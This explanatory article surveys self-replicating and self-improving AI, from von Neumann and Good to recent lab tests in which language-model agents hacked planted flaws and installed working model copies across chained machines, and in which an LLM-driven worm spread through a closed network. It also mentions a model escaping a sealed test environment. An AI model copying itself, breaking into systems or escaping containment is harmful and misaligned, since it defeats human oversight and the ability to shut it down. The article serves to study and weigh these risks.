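# Self-replicating and self-improving AI: would it lead to competition and existential risk?

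## What are self-replication and self-improvement, and why do people worry about them?

An AI system self-replicates when it produces a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. It self-improves when it makes itself or its successor more capable. The improvement is recursive if each better system is also better at making the next one. Mathematicians were already discussing machines with these abilities in the 1940s. Some researchers now consider the combination an existential risk, meaning it could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Others agree that AI systems can already do a fair amount of copying and improving but doubt that this will lead to disaster.

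Most of the systems discussed here run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what text comes next. As a result of this training, they can write code and operate a computer.

### The parts of an AI system, and what it means to copy one

A trained language model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the file has copied the model. The file does nothing until a computer loads it into memory and runs text through it. This process, called inference, produces only more text.

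Engineers enable a model to act by putting a harness around it, which is ordinary software that passes text to the model and carries out the actions it writes back. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version. The harness sends the model a prompt that states a goal and lists the kinds of action available. The model writes some reasoning and then its next action, perhaps a command to run. The harness runs the command, adds the action and its result to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. This loop repeats until the model outputs a message that it has finished or something else ends the run. Many harnesses also let the model keep notes in files so that it can resume an unfinished job.

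A deployed system therefore consists of weights, a harness, a prompt with any accumulated notes, and the hardware underneath. A system that "copies itself" may copy more or fewer of these parts. The harness, prompt and notes are the easiest to copy because they take up little space. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, the new harness contacts the same servers as the old one. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, do not count this as self-replication, because the developer could switch off the original and the copy together. They require a separate running copy that has the same functions and survives if the original stops. That means copying the weights as well, then installing and starting everything on the new machine, which is why they mostly tested open-weight models, whose weights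 anyone can download and run. The hardware itself is never copied, so each copy has to find its own.

Tests of self-replication do not always involve a model copying itself. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 set up working copies on other machines in 81% of attempts, but they were copies of Qwen, an open-weight model, not of Opus itself. This is not self-replication by the definition Pan and colleagues use, although a working Qwen copy can go on to make more copies of itself.

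*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes several ways a model can reproduce besides copying its file exactly: it can write a program that trains a new model from scratch, mutate a copy of its own weights, teach a "child" model using its own output, or copy its weights and then train the copy further. Exact copying takes little compute and passes on everything, but the copies are identical, so selection has no differences to act on. Teaching allows for differences, but Hintze estimates that for a real pre-trained model it takes billions of tokens (word fragments) and days of processor time per child.

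### What an AI system can improve

Self-improvement also depends on which part of the system changes. An agent can rewrite its own harness or notes without changing the model's weights. It might write itself a better search tool, or record that an approach failed so that it does not try it again. This takes minutes and needs no special hardware, but the model's own abilities stay the same.

A system can change itself more deeply by training its own weights further, usually on new examples of a task. This is called fine-tuning. A language model cannot ordinarily read its own weights, as Hintze points out, so it has to work on the weight file from outside, with the same tools a human engineer would use. It also needs access to that file and enough compute (processors and time on them) for the training.

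Designing a successor is the most demanding kind. The system plans and trains a new model, choosing the data, running the experiments and testing the result. The old model gains nothing from this and may well be switched off. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from the maker of the Claude models, reserves the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for a system that does all of this autonomously, and says "We are not there yet". This is stricter than the definition given at the start. A company whose models speed up its staff's work on the next model already has a recursive loop, though one that includes people.

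### Von Neumann, Good and the Asilomar principle

The mathematician John von Neumann described a self-reproducing machine to a small group at the Institute for Advanced Study in June 1948. He presented the general design again in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which were published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He wanted to explain how living things reproduce without loss and have evolved into more complex forms. This was puzzling because machines that build machines would be expected to produce simpler and simpler ones. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another must contain a full description of it as well as instructions for building it.

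His answer was a design in four pieces. Machine A builds any machine X when supplied with a description of it, written φ(X). Machine B copies descriptions. Machine C is a controller: it has B copy the description, has A build X from one of the copies, then attaches the remaining copy to X and releases the pair. The fourth piece is a description of the other three. With that in place,

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) produces (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C),

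and the offspring can do the same again. The description does double duty. A follows it as instructions, and B duplicates it without interpreting it, so it never has to contain a description of itself.

Von Neumann then added an arbitrary machine, D, to the set. A random change in the part of the description that covers D produces offspring that have a modified D and pass it on, while a change in the part that covers A, B or C usually produces offspring that cannot reproduce. He wanted the definition of self-reproduction to include this kind of heritable mutation, because otherwise a growing crystal would qualify, and copying a weight file exactly is closer to crystal growth.

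He also conjectured that machines below some critical size can only make simpler machines, while above it the process "can become explosive", with each machine making others more complex than itself. He guessed that this threshold lay in the millions of parts, but admitted that he had no proper measure of complication. In a later manuscript, he said that the question of whether machines could evolve towards greater efficiency had to be formulated more clearly before anyone could answer it.

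By then, people were already discussing the idea that machines could overtake humans. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The British statistician I. J. Good described how this might happen. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined building a machine with the potential of a human baby, educating it, teaching it how it was made, and asking it to design a larger and cheaper one. He expected science to then advance far faster than ever before, and guessed that this would happen in 1978. He also briefly noted two complications. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, but he thought people could get around this by letting it improve itself instead. Several such machines might also come into conflict,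 so he wanted only one to exist eventually, under the control of the United Nations.

The best-known version came three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine soon, so Good did not mean it as a warning. The argument does not establish how fast machines would improve, because each improvement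 might be harder to find than the one before.

In 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, drew up 23 principles from a conference at Asilomar in California. Number 22 in its *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) calls for "strict safety and control measures" on systems that recursively self-improve or self-replicate in ways that could bring "rapidly increasing quality or quantity". The California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) counts 5,720 signatures, 1,797 of them from AI and robotics researchers. Principle 22 makes no forecast and leaves open whether quality and quantity are one danger or two. Pan and colleagues go further and read the principles as a warning that the two abilities are enough for AI to outsmart humanity.

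### Autonomous replication and adaptation

By 2023 language models could operate computers, clumsily, and the people who tested them for dangerous abilities needed something more concrete than an intelligence explosion. Kinniment and colleagues, working at the evaluation group now called METR, proposed "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. A system has this capability to the extent that it can do four things on its own:

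- make money;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its weights and harness on new machines and make improvements to itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

Von Neumann imagined his automata floating in an unlimited supply of free parts, but a language model that escaped its developers' control would have to pay for its processors or steal them. Half of the list is therefore about resources.

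METR deliberately left a model's ability to steal its own weights out of its definition of ARA. Weights can also leak, or a person can steal them, and METR wanted to know what a system could do after that. METR worried about ARA because it would make other risks hard to bound. An evaluator can roughly estimate what one supervised copy might do in an afternoon, but not what thousands or millions of unsupervised copies might do over several years, during which they could fine-tune themselves, write better harnesses or even train successors. The four agents that METR tested in 2023 completed only the easiest of twelve tasks, all of which METR judged easier than ARA itself.

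According to Pan and colleagues, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all list self-replication among the gravest risks, under slightly different names. Britain's AI Security Institute split it into parts that it could test separately, and the task list in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers obtaining weights, obtaining resources, replicating onto compute, and persistence. All of these tests measure capability, which is whether a system can do something when it tries. They don't measure propensity, which is whether it tends to try, and a high score on one is poor evidence about the other.

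### The argument in five premises

The fullest version of the worry joins replication and improvement to a claim about evolution. It has five premises:

1. AI systems can copy themselves.
2. AI systems can improve themselves.
3. People hand the process of making and running AI systems over to the systems.
4. The resulting variants compete, and some leave more copies than others.
5. This selection favours traits that harm people.

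Some worries about these systems don't depend on all five. *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry), distinguishes a breeder setting, in which people decide which AI variants to copy, from an ecosystem setting, in which variants spread by their own success. This distinction lets us separate four simpler worries.

| Worry | Copies itself | Improves itself | People hand over | Variants compete | Selection favours harm |
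|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computer worm | yes | no | no | no | no |
| A single runaway system | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Evolution in a breeder setting | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Evolution in an ecosystem setting | yes | not strictly | yes, or people lose control | yes | yes |

A worm is a program that spreads copies of itself from computer to computer. It can do great damage without improving itself, and an AI system that spread in the same way would be dangerous even if it never improved. Good's ultraintelligent machine, by contrast, has no rivals and doesn't need to copy itself. It needs only the ability to design a better machine and people who let it continue. Anthropic describes a present-day version of this worry, in which the occasional misbehaviour of today's models could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them.

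In both of these worries, the harm comes from something other than selection. The worm might be harmful because its author was malicious or made a mistake. The runaway system is harmful because its goal conflicts with what people want, and how it got that goal still needs to be explained. In the evolutionary worries, selection is the explanation, because harmful traits appear and spread by helping their bearers get copied, even if nobody intended them.

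In a breeder setting, the systems need neither copy nor improve themselves, since developers do both. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that this can still go wrong, because developers can judge a very complex system only by its behaviour, and a rare but catastrophic failure may never show up while they are watching. An ecosystem setting requires copying outside human control, and the copies must differ in ways they pass on. Such differences can come from self-improvement, but also from people who modify open-weight models, which is why the table has "not strictly" in that cell.

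The full argument is the hardest to establish, because it fails if any one of its premises fails. Refuting it would not remove the risks from the worm and the runaway system. Its critics mostly dispute the evolutionary steps. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry objects that selection alone does not make AI selfish, because the result depends on which traits the environment rewards and who controls reproduction. According to Müller and colleagues, Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat. He thinks they overstate how close it is. They reply that AI developers disclose too little for anyone to be confident about the timing, and that regulators should act before the evidence is in because the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society.

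## Is copying and improving easier for an AI system than for an organism?

Copying a trained model takes minutes or hours, and unlike an animal's offspring, the copy has everything the original learned in training. But a language model needs a computer that somebody else has built, while a bacterium builds its own body out of sugar and salts. The table compares a language model with *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, and with people.

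| | *E. coli* | Human | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to make a copy | about 20 minutes in ideal conditions | nine months | minutes to hours to send the weights |
| Time before the copy can reproduce | about 20 minutes | well over a decade | seconds to minutes of loading, if hardware is free |
| Copying errors | a mutation in roughly one division in a thousand | about 60 to 70 new mutations per child | none in a plain file copy |
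| Passes on what it learned | hardly at all | only by teaching | yes, if the learning is in the weights or notes |
| Takes parts from other lineages | yes, genes from other bacteria | only by mating within the species | yes: merged weights, add-ons, code and notes |
| Where new variants come from | random mutation | random mutation and reshuffled genes | mostly deliberate changes |
| Makes its own machinery | yes | yes | no |

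### The arithmetic of one copy

Sending a model over a network takes N × b / r seconds, where N is the number of weights, b is the number of bits per weight, and r is the speed of the link in bits per second. Developers usually train models with 16 bits per weight. They can round the weights to 8 or 4 bits afterwards, but this reduces the model's quality somewhat.

The smallest model that could write a working self-replicating program in Hintze's tests had 27 billion weights. At 4 bits per weight, a model of that size fills 13.5 GB and would take 108 seconds to send over a link of 1 gigabit per second, about what a good home or office connection provides. A model with 5 trillion weights at 8 bits each fills 5 TB and would take about 11 hours over the same link.

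The smaller model copies about ten times as fast as the bacterium divides, while the larger one takes about thirty times as long as the bacterium. Both copy far faster than people reproduce, since human generations last 25 to 30 years. But this compares copying a file with growing a body. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it would fit in less than 1 GB and cross the same link in about six seconds. People reproduce slowly because a child has to grow and then learn to speak, read and work, not because there is too much information to copy. A model's file already contains the results of its learning, but a copy can skip the growing only if a suitable computer is ready.

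Links inside data centres are much faster. Engineers have good measurements of transfers there because reinforcement learning, a common kind of training, involves repeatedly sending updated weights to running copies of a model. *fabric-lib* (2025) describes software that sends a model's trillion weights from 256 GPUs (the processors that most models run on) to 128 others in 1.3 seconds. In a smaller system that *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes, 260 GB of weights took about 0.7 seconds to reach each receiving machine, but 15 to 18 seconds passed before the copies were running again. Most of the delay came from gathering, converting and loading the weights.

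*WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia et al., 2026) explains why copying a model is not always as simple as copying a file. Training and inference software divide the same weights among processors differently, and may also reorder, pack or round them differently, so the weights have to be converted when they move from one to the other. In one production system, GPUs sat idle for up to 27% of the total running time while waiting for weights. Copying a finished model between identical machines avoids most of this conversion. But all the systems in the paper already had the right software installed, and a copy on an unfamiliar machine would have to install that too.

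### Running the copy

A model has to fit into fast memory before it can produce text. The 13.5 GB model fits on a single high-end gaming card. An Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory, so the weights of the 5 TB model alone would fill 63 of them, leaving almost no room for the text the model is working on. At up to 700 watts each, those GPUs would draw up to about 44 kilowatts, not counting cooling, compared with about 100 watts for a resting person. Newer GPUs have more memory, so fewer would be needed, but the model would still require data-centre equipment.

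Without that equipment, the 5 TB copy is only a file on a disk, not another working system. It can stay there for years, like a bacterial spore in dry soil, and still run when a machine becomes available. This durability is an advantage over animals.

### Hinton's argument from identical weights

Geoffrey Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, attributes the advantages of digital minds to the separation of software from hardware in digital computers. Making the same program give the same result on every chip takes a lot of energy and precise manufacturing, but it lets the same weights run on any suitable machine. Hinton calls such a model immortal because what it has learned survives the destruction of the hardware.

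A brain, by contrast, uses very little power because it exploits the quirks of its own cells, but its connection strengths would be useless in any other brain, so its knowledge dies with it. Hinton imagines analog computers that would be "mortal" in the same sense. An old one could pass on its knowledge only by having a younger one imitate its outputs, a process he describes as slow and painful.

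Identical weights also allow copies to pool what they learn while they are running. Suppose K copies start with the same weights, w, and each works through different data. Copy number 1 calculates a change to its weights, Δw₁, that would improve its performance on its own data, copy number 2 calculates Δw₂, and so on. Any given weight does the same job in every copy, so a program can average the changes and apply the result to all of them:

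new w = w + (Δw₁ + Δw₂ + … + Δw_K) / K

Every copy now has some of what all the others learned. Two people have to talk instead, because no connection in one brain corresponds to a particular connection in the other. Hinton's 2025 version of the claim, quoted on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, is that averaging makes digital minds "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information".

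The mechanism is well established, since developers use it whenever they train one model on many processors at once. The figure of millions is less exact, because although a spoken sentence carries perhaps a hundred bits and one round of averaging moves billions of numbers, most of those numbers contribute very little to any particular piece of knowledge. Models also need a great deal of data. According to Hintze, even Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, trained on about 36 trillion tokens, which would take a person more than two thousand lifetimes of non-stop reading. Pooling partly makes up for how little a model learns from each example.

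In practice, the copies also have to start with the same weights and average their changes often. If they train separately for too long, their weights no longer correspond, and averaging them can degrade both.

### Inheriting what a model has learned

Biologists call inheritance "Lamarckian" when offspring receive traits their parents acquired during life. Organisms mostly don't inherit this way, but a copy of a model keeps what the original learned in training. *Instrumental succession* also applies the term to pre-training, in which the words and phrases that people use most often become part of the model.

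Passing on what a model learns on the job can be harder than copying its weights. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes deployed models as "frozen artefacts", which change only when they give rise to successors, for example through fine-tuning or retraining. If a model has spent a year answering customers' questions, a copy of its weights contains nothing from that year. Unless the software running the model saved notes, a developer has to collect the records and train on them, which costs far more than copying a file.

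Reproduction takes even more time and computation when a parent teaches its child instead of handing over its weights. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B as the parent and a child that started with random weights. The parent's file is about 1.2 GB at 16 bits per weight and would cross the 1-gigabit link in ten seconds. Teaching the child with 2 billion tokens took about two days on an H200, a data-centre GPU. On a set of benchmarks, the child then recovered only about a third of the parent's lead over random guessing. It did worst on text least like what the parent writes unprompted. Hintze could not tell from the results whether more teaching would close the gap. Repeating the original pre-training would have taken around 10²³ arithmetic operations, far beyond the budget of a university group.

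Exact copying also produces no variation for selection to act on. In organisms, chance and the resources that accurate copying takes keep the mutation rate above zero. Hintze found that the rate could fall to zero in tiny language models. In 12 evolving populations, a change disabled the line of code that mutated the models' weights, and every child after that was identical to its parent.

### Borrowed parts and deliberate changes

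An animal can get a useful gene only from its parents or from a mutation. Bacteria can also pick up genes from other lineages, and resistance to antibiotics often spreads this way. Müller and colleagues argue that AI systems can do this more easily, in a sort of plug-and-play evolution. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes the parts involved, including adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves, and merges, which combine the weights of several models into one. A model that can program could also find public code for an ability it lacks and add it to its harness. Müller and colleagues compare this to cancer, which uses developmental programs already in its host's genome.

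Some of this copying and improvement is routine. Sakana AI's *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* builds on earlier work in which the company used evolutionary search to find good ways to merge existing models. But there are limits that resemble the barriers between species. An adapter works only with the type of model it was made for, and merging works best when the models have a recent common ancestor. Notes and code are easier to transfer because any capable model can read them.

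The best data on how models descend from one another come from *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), which reconstructed family trees for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where people share them. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations, but only two of its 18 children had children of their own. Merged models have more than one parent, so some of the families aren't trees.

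Laufer and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than they resemble the parent. If mutation were random, each child would differ from the parent in its own way, and siblings would resemble the parent more than each other. Instead, the children tended to change in the same direction, for instance from supporting many languages to supporting only English. This is good evidence that the variation has a direction, but the study measured it in the models' descriptions (licence, language, task and so on) rather than in their weights, and it was mostly people who chose the direction.

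*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) bears on how much it would matter if AI systems chose their own changes. It compares three kinds of adaptation in a mathematical model. Individuals choose between two actions, and those that choose wrongly leave no offspring. At first the best strategy is to take one of the actions 40% of the time. Then the environment changes and the best strategy is to take it 60% of the time, which only one individual in ten thousand already does. Lo and Zhao count the generations until the population has recovered 99% of the growth it lost by following the old strategy.

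- With natural selection alone, this takes about 145 generations.
- If individuals also learn, closing 10% of the gap in each generation and passing the improvement on, it takes 22.
- If each individual also generates a variant of itself before learning, it takes 6.2. Ten variants per generation, with only the best one kept, bring this down to 3.9.

These large differences partly follow from the model's assumptions. Every variant in the model moves towards the right answer, by a random amount of up to half the remaining distance, whereas real attempts to improve a program often make it worse. With these numbers, learning beats selection in the long run only if it closes more than about 7.8% of the gap per generation, and Lo and Zhao chose 10%, which is not far above that. They also show that individuals who judge their variants against the wrong target approach the wrong behaviour just as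 quickly, and get there sooner if they try more variants.

### A virus, a crop or a free-living organism?

None of these advantages lets a model make a chip. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, a 2022 article, treats this kind of dependence on humans as decisive. It argues that computers cannot succeed humans unless they learn to replicate without any human help and keep getting better at it.

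Hintze thinks the standard is too strict, because no known organism meets it. People need a mate, and they need amino acids that their bodies can't make. A virus relies on its host for nearly everything, including the machinery that copies it. In *Darwin’s LLMs*, the blogger bturtel makes a similar point using Richard Dawkins's distinction between replicators, which get copied, and the vehicles that carry them. A replicator does not have to build its own vehicle, and viruses evolve faster than most cellular life.

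AI systems can evolve even if they depend on people, just as viruses evolve while depending on their hosts. But this doesn't show that AI systems could survive without people. A virus that killed every host would die out. If AI systems lost the people who run chip factories and power stations, they would last only as long as the existing equipment, unless machines had taken over that work.

The largest models are more closely comparable to crops. Companies build data centres for them, supply the power and decide which versions to keep, much as farmers prepare fields and choose seed. Boudry, writing in Quillette, calls this domestication and expects people to select for docility and obedience. According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues reply that bigger fruit or more milk does not help a plant or a cow escape, whereas greater cognitive ability might help an AI system do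 so. That is a fair objection to relying on the comparison for safety, but the systems still depend on companies for data centres and power.

A small open-weight model on a hijacked computer is more like a virus, since it uses machinery built for another purpose. But the cells a virus infects can multiply on their own, while the supply of computers grows only when people manufacture them. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests another possibility, a symbiosis in which parents' AI devices pass their algorithms to the children's devices. This would tie AI reproduction to human reproduction.

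No AI system today resembles a free-living organism. AI systems still have an advantage in being able to copy themselves exactly, inherit training, pool what they learn and borrow parts, because none of this depends on who made the hardware. Speed is an advantage mainly for small models, which can run on equipment millions of people own. The most capable models can copy their files almost anywhere but can run in far fewer places. Hintze thinks the computing demands of current models would make it easy to detect one spreading covertly, but adds that better hardware and algorithms may change this.

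## Can today's AI systems copy themselves, and do they do it unasked?

Several AI systems have copied themselves onto other machines in laboratory tests, and their success rates have risen quickly since 2024. In nearly all of these tests, researchers told the system to copy itself and removed some of the obstacles found in real networks. In early experiments, the system had open access to the target machine. In later ones, it had to break in, keep copying itself from one machine to the next, or cope with cheap and unfamiliar hardware. Far fewer experiments have tested whether systems copy themselves without being asked.

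### Tests with open access to the target

Pan and colleagues reported the first well-known result on AI self-copying in December 2024. They gave two open-weight models software for running commands, unrestricted access to the machine where the copy would run, and an instruction to replicate. Only a separate, working copy counted as a success. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights, succeeded in half of its trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 72 billion, in nine out of ten. In 2025 they tested 32 systems, and 11 could copy themselves. The smallest of these had 14 billion weights and could run on a personal computer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on similar tasks and judged the risk minimal.

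These models' files were already on a machine they had permission to use, so they did not have to break into or pay for anything. The job was ordinary system administration: find the files, copy them, install the software that runs them, start it and check that it responds. A person could automate all of this with a short script, but the script would stop at the first error its author did not expect, whereas the models could often diagnose the error and try something else. METR's 2023 agents were much worse at recovering from such errors.

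In April 2025, Black and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which breaks replication into parts and scores each separately. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. Some, such as passing the identity checks that cloud companies run on new customers, are much harder than anything Pan and colleagues set. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families.

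That score is easy to misread because RepliBench counts a task as passed if any one of ten attempts works. A model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts would still score about 50%. RepliBench also doesn't test whether a model can do all the parts in sequence, where a failure at any stage can stop the whole job. A job with four stages that each work half the time would succeed only one time in 16. Black and colleagues concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving fast. Later figures from the institute, cited by Air and colleagues, show success on its replication tests rising from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

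### Palisade's test: breaking in first

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested the whole sequence, including the break-in that Pan and colleagues had skipped. They put an agent on one machine and a web application on another, and planted one easily exploited flaw in the application. In a single prompt, they told the agent to take control of the second machine and install a working model there, along with a harness and prompt. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered test questions.

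| Model running the attempt | Model it copied | Attempts | Refusals | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 0% | 0% |
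| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 124 | 77 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | itself | 26 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | itself | 31 | 0 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 59 | 11 | 33% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen3.5-122B rather than themselves because they couldn't access their own weights, which are on their developers' servers. Air and colleagues included Claude and GPT to estimate how well open-weight models might do once they catch up.

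All three Claude models took control of the target in nearly every attempt, because the flaw was so easy to find. Opus 4 did so in all 36 of its attempts, but it moved the weights across in only eight and had a working copy running in two. Opus 4.5 took control in all 37 of its attempts, moved the weights in 32 and got a copy working in six. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 and got a copy working in 29. The share of attempts that produced a working copy therefore rose from 6% to 81%, across models released nine months apart, because the models got better at moving the weights and getting the copy running.

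With only 36 attempts, the true success rate for Opus 4.6 could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%. That uncertainty is small compared with the difference between its success rate and Opus 4's.

Qwen3.6-27B is the more important case for self-replication in the strict sense. It copied all 27 billion of its weights, along with its harness, in a third of the attempts it did not refuse. It ran on a single A100, an older data-centre GPU that rents for one or two dollars an hour. The two 35-billion-weight models in the table are successive versions of the same design, and the rate of working copies rose from zero with the older one to 13% with the newer. The set-up gave the open-weight models some help by having the agent that broke in start a second agent to do the copying, so that neither would run out of room for the text it had to keep track of.

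### Can the copies make copies?

Air and colleagues also tested whether the new copies could copy themselves. In one demonstration, they rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and planted a different security flaw in each of the three targets. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine with a single prompt. It took over the American machine and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same in India. The whole process took 2 hours 41 minutes, without human intervention. The last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment.

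The demonstration left out the search for targets. The researchers configured each machine so the agent could reach the next one by a name given in the prompt. A replicator on the open internet would have to find machines it can reach and break into, and that have a large enough GPU. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle today, because few internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs.

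In repeated trials with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, most attempts to continue the chain failed. Excluding refusals, the first hop worked in 19% of attempts, the second in 9% and the third in 6%. Of all 421 attempts at the third hop, 327 ended in a refusal and six in a working copy. Refusals followed no obvious pattern, as the model refused 62% of the time at the first hop and never at the second. They are not a reliable way to stop a chain, because anyone with the weights of an open model can train them away.

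A population of AI copies can grow even if most copying attempts fail, provided each copy makes more than one working copy on average. That average is the number of machines a copy tries multiplied by its success rate. If one attempt in three succeeds, a copy that tries four machines makes 1.3 working copies on average, so the population grows. If only 6% succeed, it would have to try at least 17 machines to replace itself. Each attempt takes 30 to 60 minutes, so time would not limit growth, but a shortage of suitable targets might.

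### What security experts made of it

Security experts mostly objected to the test targets. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He said the research was valuable but expected much less alarming results in a company network with even moderate monitoring. Michał Woźniak, an independent security expert, answered "No, not at all" when asked whether he would lose sleep over the paper, according to *ai can hack computers and clone itself researchers watched*, an article from an AI-run newsroom.

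Air and colleagues concede most of this. Their targets had no firewall, no intrusion detection and no limit on repeated requests, and the applications held login details that real ones rarely expose. They reply that hacking ability is advancing separately, and that their contribution is to demonstrate the copying that follows a break-in. They cite Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found and exploited real flaws and escaped from a sealed test environment, though it did not copy any weights. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it also means that no single test has combined a realistic break-in with a full copy.

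A second objection is that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network would look very suspicious, according to Watkins, an expert cited in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Watkins says that nothing as powerful as Mythos could currently replicate this way, and is more worried about criminals using AI agents to speed up the attacks they already make.

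The objection is strongest for the largest models. The files for Qwen3.5-122B came to about 119 GB, which is hard to miss on a monitored network. A 27-billion-weight model at 4 bits per weight is about a ninth of that size. Air and colleagues also argue that defenders would be too slow, since companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. But that figure covers all kinds of intrusion, including those by people who take care not to disturb anything. A machine that receives a huge file and runs its GPU at full power is easier to spot.

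Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, drew a far stronger conclusion than the critics. In remarks to The Guardian that Futurism repeats, he warned that a rogue AI would soon be impossible to shut down because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. His group's longest chain of copies covered four machines, all prepared by the researchers. The experiments support his claim that AI is heading toward this danger much better than his claim that it is near.

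### A worm that works out its own attacks

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that also had to find its own targets, within a closed network. It uses an open-weight language model to examine each machine and devise an attack for it. Ordinary worms, such as WannaCry, which locked hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, carry a fixed set of attacks, so they stop spreading once people repair the flaws they rely on.

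The researchers released the worm in an isolated network of 33 machines, a mixture of Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. They had given each machine common, real-world flaws. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without human help. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws, gained a high level of control over 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies in each run averaged about five generations, and the longest in any run was seven.

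Some of these copies were incomplete. On a machine with a GPU, the worm installed the language model and could run by itself. On weaker machines it installed only the harness, which sent requests to a model on an infected GPU machine. By Pan and colleagues' definition, a harness-only copy is not a full replica, because it stops working if it loses contact with every infected GPU machine. But it lets the worm spread through devices that cannot run the model, and the attacker pays nothing for the computing.

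The model was small enough to run on one GPU, and earlier researchers had dismissed models of that size as too weak for this work. Such models lose track of passwords they found an hour before, retry attacks that have already failed and write code with simple errors. Guan and colleagues made up for these weaknesses with an elaborate harness that divided the job into phases, stored discoveries and supplied technical facts when the model needed them. They argue that small models had done badly because they lacked information, not reasoning ability. If they are right, tests that use a plain harness underestimate what a small model can do with a better one. The result also depended heavily on human engineering, which the model only had to copy.

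The 62% is weak evidence of how far such a worm would get in a real network, since the researchers made sure every machine had a way in. The worm was also slow, infecting about three machines a day. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately gave it no means of hiding. They have withheld the code and the details of the harness.

The worm's use of new flaws applies more directly to real networks. By reading published warnings, it exploited three flaws that became public only in 2026, after the model's training had ended. WannaCry struck months after a fix for the flaw it used was available, and many organisations still had not installed it. A worm that acts on a warning within days would leave them much less time. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, where several of the researchers work, did not take part in the study. In Scientific American's *Scientists just built a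 powerful AI computer worm*, he called it a "wake-up call" to develop countermeasures quickly.

### Television boxes instead of data centres

All of these replicators needed at least one machine with a powerful GPU. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) examines whether cheap household devices could replace that machine. Zhou and Freeman are on the Anthropic team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Much of the argument about their work is over how far its separate experiments can be treated as one result.

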